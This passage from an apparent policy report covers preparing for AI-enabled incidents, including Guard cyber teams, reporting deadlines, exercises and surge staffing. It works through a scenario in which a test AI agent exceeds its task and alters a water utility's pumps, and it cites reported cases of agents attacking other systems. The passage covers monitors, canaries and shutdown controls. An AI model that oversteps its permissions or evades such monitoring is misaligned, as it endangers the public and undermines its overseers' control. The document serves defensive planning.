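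Regular military help could also discourage civilian spending on security, because a county that expects free specialists from the Guard after every attack has less reason to pay for its own staff. The cases above don't establish that this happens. Winona County suffered two attacks within months, but it had begun to strengthen its network, and small local governments had too few specialists before the Guard took on this work. A county of 50,000 people could hardly justify its own full-time response team, so sharing one across the state makes sense. The state can limit dependence by making each deployment temporary and requiring the county to correct the weaknesses the team finds. If the same county needs the same help every year, the state probably needs more civilian staff.

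The legal and political objections concern who sends the troops and what they may see. Guard members under Title 10 fall under the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the military's role in law enforcement. It is less certain whether the Act applies under Title 32 when the President has requested the mission. In 2020, Guard units from eleven states went to Washington, D.C., during protests. The law professor Steve Vladeck argued that either the law let the President bring Guard units there for any federal purpose, or the units were there illegally. Dugas thinks Congress should narrow the provision.

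In June 2025 President Trump took thousands of California National Guard members into federal service against the governor's wishes. That September a federal judge ruled that the use of troops in Los Angeles had violated the Posse Comitatus Act, and the government appealed. Such disputes may make a hospital or city hesitate to let a military team into its network.

Fifteen analysts repairing a county's computers at its request may come across medical records, tax files and police reports, even though their role is very different from that of troops at a protest. A written agreement should limit them to the systems they need, forbid them to keep copies and leave evidence for any prosecution to the police or the FBI. State active duty is the easiest status to defend because the team answers to an elected governor whom the county has asked for help. Washington, D.C., doesn't have this option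 because its National Guard is always under federal control.

### The 2014 proposal for cyber civil support teams

The US already has a full-time National Guard team in every state for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear emergencies. In *Avoiding the Next Failure of Imagination* (2014), Gent Welsh, then a colonel in the Washington Air National Guard, proposed a cyber version. Each of the 54 states and territories would have a team of 14, able to deploy within four hours. A threat-intelligence director at Microsoft, who also advised Washington's State Guard, came up with the design.

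Each team would have a commander, a deputy and 12 specialists working in pairs. Two pairs would examine damaged machines, two would analyse logs and signs of intrusion, and two would search for further evidence of the attacker. The team would also advise local officials on the likely consequences and help them ask for more support. Between incidents, the team would check power companies, water plants and other infrastructure for weaknesses and get to know the people who run them.

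Only four members would serve full time. The other ten would keep their civilian jobs, partly because those jobs would keep their skills current. Welsh estimated these annual costs at 2014 prices:

| | One team | 54 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries and benefits | $756,492 | $40.9 million |
| Training, equipment and travel | $154,000 | $8.3 million |
| Total | $910,492 | $49.2 million |

Civilian capacity was limited at the time. Homeland Security's specialists in industrial control systems had visited 31 energy companies in three years. Welsh calculated that at that rate they would need about 20 years to visit all of the more than 200 energy utilities. He also wanted a standing budget for deployments, like the one the existing civil support teams had, so that a cyber team could deploy without waiting for the Pentagon to approve the money.

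Congress was already considering two bills to create Guard cyber teams in every state. The Pentagon opposed them because it feared they would take money and attention from the forces it was building for Cyber Command, and neither became law. The Guard has since acquired much of what Welsh wanted. DysruptionHub describes network defence units that can support civilian agencies, and separate Cyber Protection Teams that can join domestic responses when authorised. The choice now is whether to give such teams a permanent domestic mission, with their own money and deadlines.

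The case for doing so is good because the state would know whom to call, and the team would already know the local hospitals and power companies. The four-hour deadline is the weak point. The chemical and biological teams can leave within three hours because all 22 members serve full time, whereas ten of Welsh's 14 would be at work elsewhere. Some might work for the companies under attack. In a common-cause incident, every state would also want to keep its own team at home.

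States could keep the full-time core and change the deadline. The four full-time members would connect remotely within an hour, and the part-time members would follow within a day if their employers could spare them. The team would also need someone who can read an AI agent's logs and has contacts at the main developers, a role Welsh had no reason to include in 2014. A few states should try this first, with unannounced drills that record how many members report for duty. The trial should also measure costs, because Welsh's figures are estimates by an officer whose organisation would have received the money.

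### When to call on the military

The answers to these objections lead to a short test for any domestic request. The British conditions for military aid are similar. A request should pass all four parts:

1. **A named task.** The request describes a result, such as checking 60 rebuilt servers before the hospital reconnects them.
2. **A civil request.** The civilian lead asks for the help, with the consent of whoever owns the systems, and continues to set priorities.
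3. **A capability civilians lack.** Neighbouring services, contractors and civilian agencies either do not have the people or equipment, or cannot deliver them in time.
4. **An exit condition.** The request states what will end the mission and sets a date for reviewing it if that has not happened.

The test covers support to civilians. If a foreign state attacks the country, the armed forces have their own duty to defend it, but they should still apply the test before sending anyone into a hospital's network. In practice it would sort requests like this:

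| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| "Send the Guard to deal with the AI attack" | Fails, because it has no task and no end |
| Fifteen specialists to check the 60 servers, until hospital staff accept the last one, with a review after 14 days | Passes if the state's technology agency and contractors cannot do it in time |
| Satellite links for five hospitals until the telephones work again | Passes if no commercial supplier can install them sooner |
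| Soldiers to make a software company switch off its agent | Fails, because the government lacks a legal power, which soldiers cannot supply |
| A military operation against the attacker's server abroad | Outside the test; the President and the Pentagon decide |

The third part should not cause delay. A duty officer can call contractors, neighbouring states and the Guard at the same time, and cancel the request to the Guard if a civilian team can get there first. At the 14-day review, the hospital would have to explain which servers are still unchecked and why a contractor cannot take over.

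## What should a joint response plan contain, and has one been tested?

In a joint response plan, officials and companies agree beforehand who will act at each step of a serious AI-enabled incident, what they will decide, and where their authority comes from. Requesting military help is one of many such decisions. US agencies and researchers have published guidance on parts of such a plan, and several governments have rehearsed parts, but no government is known to have tested a whole plan against an AI incident.

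Suppose a developer in California is testing an AI agent on servers it rents from a cloud company. At 23:00 on a Saturday, the agent goes beyond its task, enters the network of a water company in Arizona and starts changing the settings of pumps that supply 200,000 people and two hospitals. This is a control incident because nobody instructed the agent to do it. If the pumps fail, the water company will soon be unable to handle the incident alone.

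### Why companies are the first responders

Three companies can limit the damage before any official has heard of it:

- The water company can disconnect the pumps' controls and send staff to run them by hand.
- The cloud company can suspend the rented servers.
- The developer can stop the agent, read its logs and check whether its other agents are doing the same thing.

Participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop also expected companies to hold most of what responders need. Model providers, cloud companies and other vendors may control the technical records and the means of repair, ExecutiveGov reported. An agent may be using several tools and connected services, so isolating one machine may not stop it. The water company can protect its own pumps, but the agent may keep operating elsewhere until the developer or the cloud company acts.

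The developer can do much less when somebody else runs the model. If a criminal downloads an open-weight model and runs it on rented servers, the developer has no logs and cannot shut the model down, so responders have to rely on the hosting company. If the criminal uses his own computers, only the victims can act quickly. Planners should therefore assign the first response to whoever can stop the running agent, but prepare the owners of essential services to manage without that help.

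Workshop participants wanted contracts to include notification duties, audit rights and commitments on evidence. Such clauses would help a hospital whose own supplier fails, but not the Arizona water company, which has no contract with the developer and may never have heard of it. In a readiness checklist, SANS, a security training organisation, asks whether an organisation's plan covers a breach caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call and what to request. A water company needs the same information for AI developers that aren't its vendors. The national cyber agency could help by keeping a list of 24-hour contacts at the main developers and cloud companies.

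### The steps and the decisions

For the water company's case, a plan could assign the work like this:

| Step | Who acts | Decision | Source of authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The developer's monitoring team or the water company's control room | Is this behaviour outside the limits? | Ordinary duties of the staff |
| Notification | Whoever notices first | Whom to call while facts are missing | Company policy and, for some incidents, the law |
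| Severity call | Duty officer at the national cyber agency | What provisional level to set, and whom to wake | Delegation from the agency's head |
| Interim lead | The sector's department, or the centre of government if harm crosses sectors | Who sets priorities tonight | An agreement between departments |
| Containment | All three companies | What to stop or disconnect, and for how long | Advance approval from managers, and the cloud company's contract terms |
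| Continuity | The water company, with the city and state | Which customers come first | The company's legal duties, or state emergency powers for rationing |
| Public information | The lead agency, with the water company | What people should do now | The lead's role, and health officials' power to issue warnings |
| Recovery | The water company for its pumps, the developer for its agents | When to reconnect and restart | Senior managers, and a regulator where the law gives it a say |
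| Review | Investigators from outside the companies | What failed and who has to fix it | A law or contract that gives them the logs |

The steps overlap. The control room should disconnect the pumps as soon as they misbehave, before anyone has graded the incident or chosen a lead. While the harm stays in the water sector, the main federal contact is the EPA, according to *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

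### Detecting the agent and telling the victim

The ten voluntary practices of October 2026 from NIST, NSA and CISA cover the developer's part of the plan. They include technical controls, staff readiness, monitoring, protection of monitors, evidence, shutdown, checks before a restart, and notices to affected parties, the government and the public. Before a test begins, senior leaders should have seen a risk assessment and accepted the risk, and staff should have drilled their response.

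To detect a runaway agent, the developer first has to define what the agent may do. The agencies recommend monitoring the model, the software around it, the machine it runs on and the network. Developers can also plant canaries, decoys that raise an alarm when an agent goes outside its bounds. The National Law Review adds that the agent should have no access to the monitors or their logs, and that developers should treat the agent's output as a possible attack on the software that reads it.

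The Mitiga co-founder objects in TechRadar that this list leaves out the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts in other people's systems. The omission matters to the water company because its own access logs may be its only record of what the agent did. Those logs are also independent evidence, because the agent did not write them. He gives two examples of developers being slow to detect incidents. A false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026 went unnoticed for 72 days, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May.

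Once the developer knows which systems its agent entered, it should contact every organisation whose systems the agent compromised, including those it only passed through on the way to another target, and give their responders timelines and transcripts. The agencies also want developers to keep a channel for outside organisations to report problems, since the water company may notice the problem first.

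An urgent call of this kind differs from both information sharing and incident reporting, as described in NIST's workshop slides *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments. Incident reporting is a formal notification to a designated public body. If a developer treats its first call to the water company as a formal report, it may not call until lawyers have agreed on the facts.

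### What the reporting deadlines allow

Except for the planned federal rule, which applies to operators of critical infrastructure, these deadlines apply to AI developers:

| Deadline | Rule | What a government can do with a report on the last day |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | California, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Warn other likely victims, send specialists, arrange drinking water and hospital beds |
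| 2 days | EU code of practice, for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Organise mutual aid and replace tired crews |
| 72 hours | New York, from 1 January 2027; planned US federal rule | Look for further victims and secure evidence |
| 5 days | EU code, for a serious cybersecurity breach | Check whether the same model has caused trouble elsewhere, coordinate repairs |
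| 10 days | EU code, for a death | Investigate, warn other users of the model |
| 15 days | EU code, for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment; California, for other critical safety incidents | Investigate, consider new rules or penalties |

None of these deadlines would involve a government during a one-hour attack. They also start only when the company learns of the incident or concludes that one has occurred, so they don't prevent late detection. In the Medicare case, a 72-hour deadline would have required OpenAI to email the government at least a week earlier, while a 15-day deadline might have made no difference.

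California's law defines a critical safety incident mostly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, and New York's definition is similar. An agent that reads internal files in a government portal could fall outside both. The ten practices include reporting control incidents and near-misses to NIST and the NSA, but this reporting is voluntary.

A plan could require companies to send two messages. The first, sent within an hour of a serious suspicion, would contain only what the agent had reached, what the company had shut off and whom to call. The second would be the formal report, due by the legal deadline. Some first messages would turn out to be false alarms, and companies would worry that lawyers would use early mistakes against them. A law requiring the first message would need to protect companies that made honest errors in it.

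### Warnings across borders

If the agent had also entered a Canadian water company's network, the developer could call that company and Canada's cyber agency. A warning to a Chinese company would be more delicate, because Chinese officials might see the intrusion as American spying.

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The announcement did not specify the channel's format, the institutions involved or the procedures, as Fakti.bg's *US, China set up AI incident hotline* noted. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were still establishing the channel. He limited it to serious incidents involving each country's own models, according to *США и Китай создают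 прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), an account of the official text by the Azerbaijani news agency Report. Under that limit, it is unclear whether either government would have to warn the other when a criminal in a third country misuses a downloaded model.

The two governments also need a threshold for warning each other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggested that an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country could trigger a warning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare intrusion would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. A low threshold would expose many of a country's failures to its main rival, while a high one might lead officials to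 say nothing about a small intrusion that the other side had already noticed and misread.

Triolo also pointed out that each government first needs a domestic system that makes its AI companies report serious incidents, and then technical staff to run the channel. The United States has no general federal requirement for companies to report control incidents. If a developer waited 15 days to tell anyone about one, the US government could not warn China on the first day.

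The channel could still be useful, and players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted one in place before any crisis. But Beijing would have to believe a message sent through it, and the most convincing evidence would be the agent's logs, which the developer might want to keep secret. Triolo expects that how long the channel lasts will depend on how both sides protect sensitive information.

### Grading the incident and stopping the agent

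Under the draft US cyber plan, senior officials from several agencies would grade an incident by consensus. If an incident began overnight, a duty officer could set a provisional level for them to correct in the morning. The officer would need a clear trigger, but Somani and colleagues found in their July 2025 RAND plan that nobody had defined when a loss-of-control incident should start an emergency response. They also found that developers' safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation.

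Their plan covers detection, escalation and containment. Governments, developers and others would agree on a shared definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, and governments would improve the tracking of computing resources. Developers would write escalation procedures and train with them regularly. Governments would consider compulsory reporting and safe ways for developers' employees to disclose a danger. For containment, Somani and colleagues want fast, flexible measures and more research, because firewalls and malware detection may not be enough. Containment may also fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

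This last risk is a good argument for an early trigger. The recommendations are too general for a duty officer to apply, but a plan could start with two observable triggers. The officer could declare an emergency if an agent has reached the controls of an essential service, or if the developer cannot confirm within 30 minutes that it has stopped every copy. If the declaration proves unnecessary by morning, the officer's superiors would lower the emergency level.

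Each company also has to decide what it is willing to shut down. Saul (2026), in *Incident Response Preparation AI Systems*, advises organisations to work out before an incident what they can isolate without stopping production, and what the consequences of doing nothing would be. He manages the team that helps Amazon's cloud customers with incidents. In the Arizona case the developer has the easiest choice, since it loses some research time by stopping a test agent. The cloud company might break a contract by suspending a customer's servers, so its terms should allow this in an emergency. The water company has to find enough people to run the pumps.

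The ten practices include shutdown policies for unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that stop working or show signs of tampering. Developers should automatically stop the affected runs, pause similar agents and cancel any passwords or keys the agent obtained. They should also preserve the model, the logs and records of any actions their controls rejected. Deleting the rented servers to stop the agent can also destroy the record of what it did, so the plan should tell the cloud company to suspend the servers and keep their contents until investigators have copied them.

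### Running essential services without outside help

Stopping the agent may not restore the water supply. CISA's CI Fortify guidance of 5 May 2026 tells operators of critical infrastructure to prepare for a long period on their own. According to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*, they should assume that telephones, the internet, vendors and other outside services may be unreliable, and that attackers already have some access to operational technology, the computers that control machinery such as pumps and circuit breakers.

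CISA's guidance centres on isolation and recovery. To isolate itself, an operator disconnects its control systems from business networks and other companies but keeps supplying customers. It decides beforehand which customers come first, including military sites and lifeline services, and prepares to work safely "for weeks to months". To prepare for recovery, it documents its systems, backs up important files and practises replacing equipment or working by hand, as Cybersecurity Dive reported.

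CI Fortify differs from an ordinary outage plan in how long the isolation lasts. A hospital generator may need to last two days, but a water company that disconnects for two months needs spare parts, chemicals and a staff rota. Running 20 pumping stations by hand around the clock, with one person at each, would take 84 people working 40 hours a week, before allowing for sickness or leave. Few companies keep that many trained operators. Software can also cause problems, since some control systems need to contact a licensing server before they will restart.

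The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025), published seven months before the US guidance, sets a more specific target. Australian operators should be able to isolate vital systems for three months while maintaining critical services, and to rebuild those systems rapidly. A fixed period is easier to test than "weeks to months" because an operator can check whether its stocks and staff would last that long.

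CISA wrote its guidance for a conflict with a foreign state, but the Arizona company could use the same preparations against a runaway agent. It is less clear how many operators are ready. An article in POWER, an electricity trade magazine, argues that most utilities are less isolated than they assume and that audits often find unknown connections. Its author works for Binary Defense, which sells security services, and gives no figures. CISA has begun assessing operators, but its pilot phase gives priority to infrastructure the military depends on, so an ordinary town's water company may wait some time to be assessed.

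An isolated operator also needs a radio or satellite link to the lead agency, its main customers and neighbouring companies.

### Informing the public, restarting and reviewing

By midnight the water company's customers need to know whether to boil their water, but they can learn about the AI agent later. The lead agency should issue one set of instructions, with the time of the next update, and let the companies add details about their own systems. It should say what it doesn't know, since early explanations of AI incidents can be wrong. OpenAI and Hugging Face both misjudged at first why the agents had attacked in July. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the last of the ten practices is to share details with the public as early as feasible, where appropriate.

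During recovery, the water company decides when to reconnect its pumps, and the developer separately decides when to run its agents again. Before restarting them, the developer should rebuild from copies it has verified and check that its monitors, network limits and shutdown tools work. It should also show that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. If the incident happened during training, the restart must not reinforce the agent's behaviour or make it harder to detect.

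OpenAI resumed its hacking tests days before its agents attacked Hugging Face. Replaying the compromise it had just dealt with might have exposed the weakness. Under the ten practices, the developer's leaders accept the remaining risk and record the decision. The plan should also require them to send the lead agency a copy and notify the water company, which would suffer from a second failure.

The post-incident review may be the hardest step to get right. The National Law Review's lawyers advise companies to have counsel direct investigations and after-action reports where appropriate, which can keep the documents legally privileged. This protects the company in court but may prevent the next victim from learning from the incident. In September 2026 Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill to create a five-member board that would investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging AI risks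 but not regulate. If Congress passes the bill, the board could publish findings that a developer would rather keep private.

NIST is collecting lessons in the meantime. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces the report on its May workshop, which drew more than 400 participants. Besides revising its incident-response guide, NIST plans to review its logging guidance, set up a community for exchanging lessons, and convene a task group on monitoring and containing agents. According to MeriTalk, the report warns that response procedures built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when responders apply them to AI. Participants also wanted investigators to have records of prompts and outputs, but worried about the private information in those records.

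### The exercises so far

CISA held two AI tabletop exercises in 2024. In a tabletop, a facilitator presents a scenario and participants explain what they would do. More than 50 experts from government and industry attended the first, at a Microsoft site in Reston, Virginia, according to SecurityWeek. The scenario was a cybersecurity incident serious enough to disrupt an AI system and require intervention. A participant from Cisco said OpenAI, Amazon, Nvidia, the FBI and the NSA were among those at one of the exercises.

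CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes exercises meant to find out what companies and agencies could share and how they would work together. AI companies and infrastructure operators used the second exercise to test a draft playbook, which CISA published in January 2025. The playbook is therefore the closest thing to a tested joint plan, but it deals mainly with voluntary information sharing about cybersecurity and does not settle who would lead if an AI agent cut off a city's water.

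The Institute for Security and Technology, a US research organisation, ran a broader simulation in Washington on 8 April 2025. Participants played US agencies and foreign governments, including China's. They received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI developer, then signs of foreign interference and weak infrastructure. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) quotes one participant, Peter Huang, as saying there was "no plan, no manual" for any of it. The organisers concluded that existing crisis models may not suit the speed and ambiguity of AI incidents. The simulation was a workshop held alongside a conference, and the published account gives no timings and does not compare plans, so it is better evidence of what confused participants than of how agencies would perform.

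The US Army brought 14 technology executives to the Pentagon on 27 April 2026 for a half-day exercise. In the scenario, an adversary in the Indo-Pacific used AI to attack Army networks faster than people could defend them. EIN Presswire's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* reports that the head of Army Cyber Command left with 19 points for reflection and improvement. The exercise was meant to find AI tools for military networks, so it tested little that a water company would need.

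In a 2026 simulation at CSIS, members of Congress and their staff faced suspected Chinese cyberattacks on civilian ports, freight railways and airports during a Taiwan crisis set in 2027, according to SC Media's *Lawmakers simulate AI-backed cyberattack*. The attackers used AI to steal passwords and spread false information, and attacked AI systems by prompt injection. Participants had to choose which networks to defend first and had to work with private operators.

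In the scenario for RAND's seven Societal Warfare games, held between June 2025 and April 2026, China exploited public anger about AI before attacking AI infrastructure. Smith and colleagues report that state and local officials might face such a campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies. Players also struggled to decide who was responsible in time to respond.

NATO's Cyber Coalition 2026 was much closer to a real operation. About 1,800 soldiers and civilians from 29 member states and five partners spent seven days defending simulated national networks against a team of hackers, amid alarming headlines and misinformation. Ireland's contingent of more than 90 people included staff from its health service, 18 people from the electricity company ESB, and lawyers. An Irish official said in The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026) that hackers disrupted one Irish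 team's virtual power grid for perhaps 10 or 15 minutes before the team regained control. But the newspaper found that AI played a surprisingly small part in the exercise.

| Exercise | Did participants operate systems? | Was AI central? | Were essential services involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, 2024 | No | Yes | Yes, in the second exercise |
| Institute for Security and Technology, 2025 | No | Yes | Only in the scenario |
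| US Army, 2026 | No | Yes | No |
| Congress at CSIS, 2026 | No | Yes | Only in the scenario |
| RAND Societal Warfare, 2025–2026 | No | Yes | Only in the scenario |
| NATO Cyber Coalition, 2026 | Yes, simulated ones | No | Yes |

The exercises about AI were discussions, and the one in which people operated systems was mostly not about AI. The National Guard's annual cyber exercise also uses a simulated network, but it does not test the whole chain from an AI developer to a city's emergency managers.

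### What a discussion cannot prove

In a tabletop exercise, planners can discover that two agencies each expect the other to lead, or that nobody has the developer's phone number. But they can't confirm that the developer's night engineer will answer, that a stop command will reach every copy of the agent, or that 84 people can run the pumps. They also learn little about detection, because everyone in the room knows that an incident is about to start.

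Even a discussion-based exercise needs a result that somebody can check. In Hurley's *How to get your tabletop exercise started*, security researcher Brian Donohue warns that organisations without a clear aim end up "playing infosec Dungeons and Dragons". The article recommends setting success criteria beforehand, such as response times and whether a warning reached the right people.

For the Arizona case, planners could test each uncertain step separately. They could telephone the developer without warning on a Saturday night and record how long it takes to reach someone who can stop an agent. The developer could then stop a harmless test agent while an outside observer checks that no copy is still running. The water company could run one pumping station by hand for a day, then several for a week. SANS also asks organisations whether they have rehearsed two serious incidents in the same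 week. Such a rehearsal would show whether both plans rely on the same engineer.

These drills cost money and carry some risk. A mistake at the pumping station could interrupt the water supply, and a developer won't want to stop an agent that paying customers are using. The company could begin at a station with a backup supply, and the developer could begin with an agent that has no customers. The drills wouldn't reproduce a national emergency, but they would replace guesses in the plan with measured times.

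## Where can extra specialists come from within hours or days?

A response can run short of specialists even when the plan is well rehearsed. The Arizona water company could borrow pump operators from other utilities, but it would also need someone who can read an AI agent's logs and work out what the agent might do next. In the United States, most people with these skills work for companies, universities and nonprofit research groups, according to *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a 2025 study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, republished by the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI).

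Bringing specialists into government is slow. Even the faster federal hiring routes routinely take three to six months. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most closely held intelligence can take six months to over a year. A specialist recruited at the start of the one-hour attack on the hospital group could not start work before it ended.

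### How firm the evidence is

The researchers interviewed people in government, industry, universities and nonprofits. They sketched seven possible AI crises and sorted the skills responders would need into eight categories, from testing models to recovering evidence from damaged data. They then compared hiring routes by whom an agency can hire, how it recruits, how long that takes, who pays, what work the person may do and whom conflict-of-interest rules exclude. They left out specialists who are not US citizens and ordinary competitive hiring, which is slower.

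Nobody keeps a national list of AI security specialists, so the finding that most expertise lies outside government is a judgement. The three-to-six-month figure comes partly from the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the civil service. It describes ordinary conditions, and an agency might move faster in an emergency. But earlier recruitment drives were small. LawAI's *US Tech Force* notes that the Biden administration's AI hiring campaign brought in about 250 people in a year, and that the US Digital Corps, a fellowship for young technologists, had 70 fellows in its 2024 intake.

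### Three routes into federal service

The study favours these routes for short emergency appointments:

| Route | Whom it reaches | Who pays | What blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres | The agency, the lender or both | Excludes companies and independent researchers, and needs an agreement with each lender |
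| Expert or consultant appointment | Anyone, including company staff | The agency, unless the expert waives pay | The expert may not do regular employees' work or cover staff shortages |
| Schedule A appointment | Almost anyone, depending on the category | The agency | Some categories have short time limits, and the agency cannot share the cost |

Under the first route, an agency could borrow a researcher from METR or Redwood Research, but not an engineer from Anthropic or Google. The agency must certify each new lender, and can do so only when that lender has a candidate to lend. The certification is permanent and any federal agency can rely on it, so borrowing one METR researcher for a week in a quiet month would save time in an emergency. The lender can end the assignment at any time, and LawAI expects some to do so in a crisis, when they need their experts themselves.

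The second route can reach company engineers, but agencies can't use it to cover staff shortages, which limits its value to CISA after its staff cuts. CISA could appoint an outsider with a skill it never had, but could not use the route to replace an analyst who left. MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act* reports that a Democratic committee aide expects the new House majority to try to reverse such cuts and speed up cyber hiring. That would help with ordinary work and leave the expert route for unusual skills.

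Schedule A is a set of exceptions to competitive hiring. One category, for a "critical hiring need", lets an agency appoint someone for 30 days and extend the appointment once for another 30. The researchers think an agency could use it within days or a couple of weeks, which makes it the best choice for an agency that has made no preparations. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) could also create a Schedule A category for AI emergencies without asking Congress.

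All three routes generally allow people to work only when needed. An agency can hire and clear specialists now, then leave them in their usual jobs until it calls them in. That way, the three to six months of hiring and clearance don't delay the response to an emergency.

### Clearances, and the work that doesn't need one

Security clearance requirements exclude many of the best candidates. Normally only US citizens can get a clearance, and 59 percent of the AI doctorates that American universities awarded in 2022 went to noncitizens, according to White House figures that LawAI cites. Past drug use can also disqualify or discourage applicants. The study recommends more investigators, more interim clearances and drug questions that cover fewer past years.

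A lead agency can avoid part of this problem by having uncleared specialists do most of the work on the victims' systems under a confidentiality agreement, while a few cleared people compare the findings with secret intelligence. The water company's pump settings and the developer's logs are confidential but not classified. Hugging Face and OpenAI identified the source of the July attack by comparing credentials from their own records. Dividing the work this way fails if the damaged network is itself classified, or if the evidence points to a foreign state and nobody is allowed to tell the repair team what to look for.

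### The American reserve of 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (5 June 2026) gave the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) 120 days, until 3 October, to "initiate efforts" towards an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of experts from outside government. OPM could meet that deadline simply by starting work.

On 1 December the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) mistakenly published a draft recruitment page and soon removed it. Wolfram (2026), in *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency*, relays the Washington Sun's account of the page, so the details are second-hand. Recruits would keep their jobs and advise the Defense Department in emergencies. They would need US citizenship and a security clearance, and would "help federal leaders understand where advanced models are reliable, where they fail". An OPM spokesperson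 confirmed that the draft reflected the President's order.

The United States therefore had an order and a draft web page in early December, but had announced no members. No other government is known to have an AI reserve ready to call up. The American draft describes advisers to the Pentagon, but the Arizona water company would need people working for a civilian lead to examine logs and rebuild machines. OPM would have to widen the reserve's purpose before CISA or a state could count on it.

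The reserve also has no funding from Congress and no basis in statute, so a later president could drop it, according to *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?*, a 2026 analysis by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The group wants Congress to use the annual defence act to establish a reserve of experts who already hold security clearances.

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence proposed a civilian digital reserve in 2021. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief for the America First Policy Institute, proposed a part-time reserve attached to the US Tech Force, the government's current recruitment programme for technologists.

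The 2025 study goes into more detail than any of these. Its reservists would train together, serve for short periods, and receive pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. Without job protection, an employer could refuse to release an engineer or replace her while she was away. In 2022, Congress extended such protection to one civilian group, FEMA's reservists.

### The alternatives to a reserve

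Governments can also draw on contractors, laboratories, volunteers and allies. Few of these publish response times, so the starting times below are estimates, apart from the EU's 48 hours:

| Source | Likely start | Cost to government | Clearance | Conflict of interest | Availability in a large incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI reserve | Days if members are hired and cleared, otherwise months | Training, and perhaps pay when called | Required in the US draft | High, as members keep their jobs | Falls when employers are hit |
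| Retainer contract | Hours for remote help, if signed beforehand | Standing fee plus hours worked | Only for classified work | Moderate | Falls when other clients call |
| Staff lent by an AI company | Minutes to hours for its own model | Often none for its own model | Many staff lack one | Very high | Good for its own incident, poor for others |
| National laboratories | Days, under existing contracts | Contract rates | Common | Usually low | Limited by small teams |
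| US state volunteer corps | Days | Training, expenses, sometimes wages | Background check | Moderate | Falls when employers are hit |
| Estonia's volunteer cyber unit | Hours to days | Mostly training and equipment | State vetting | Moderate | Falls when employers are hit |
| EU Cybersecurity Reserve | Answer within 48 hours, help afterwards | €36 million over three years | As the work requires | Moderate | Shared by 27 states |
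| Allied team | Hours remotely, days or weeks in person | Usually met by the lender | Host must trust the team | National interests may differ | Falls when the ally is hit too |

A retainer is the easiest of these to arrange. The government pays a company to keep specialists on call, with the price, access rules and response time agreed in advance. LawAI describes "zero-hour" contracts of this kind, and framework contracts under which an agency can order work from several approved companies. Without either, an agency may still be able to redirect an existing AI contract. In cases of "unusual and compelling urgency", federal rules also let the agency skip full competition, and a losing bidder's protest does not stop the work.

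The repair of HealthCare.gov is a useful precedent for bringing in outside specialists. The federal health insurance website failed at its launch on 1 October 2013, and engineers from Google and other technology companies joined the repair about three weeks later. Federal rules limited how long they could volunteer, so a contractor put them on its payroll. The site worked for most users by early December. A three-week wait for specialists would be too long for a water company with failing pumps.

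National laboratories and research centres such as MITRE and RAND already have government contracts and employ many citizens with security clearances. The study describes the federally funded centres as the most accessible source in the near term, though too small to be enough alone. Since the 1970s, the Department of Energy has kept scientists with ordinary research jobs at its laboratories on call for nuclear emergencies. The laboratories could provide a similar service for AI incidents if they hired enough people who work with current AI agents.

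### Volunteers, the EU's reserve and allies

Michigan founded its volunteer Cyber Civilian Corps in 2013. At first the volunteers could deploy only after the governor declared an emergency, and they apparently never did under that rule. That threshold was too high for the ordinary ransomware attacks that small towns suffer. A 2017 law let the state send the volunteers to local governments, schools and hospitals without a declaration, and protected the volunteers from many lawsuits.

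Ohio's Cyber Reserve, created under a 2019 law, reports to the general who commands the state's National Guard. Members train as volunteers and are paid when the governor calls them up. In June 2024 the reserve was among the organisations that helped Cleveland after ransomware closed its city hall. Ohio did not design the reserve for AI incidents, so few members may know how to interpret an AI agent's behaviour. They could still check backups and rebuild servers, which would free the rarer AI specialists to examine the logs.

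Estonia's volunteer cyber unit is part of the Defence League, a state-backed organisation for national defence. It grew out of the response to the 2007 cyberattacks, which disrupted Estonian banks, newspapers and government websites. Its members include specialists from private companies, who train with the people they would help. This gives a small country more expertise than its government could afford to employ full time, but a bank's security engineer cannot defend both the bank and the state if they are attacked at the same time.

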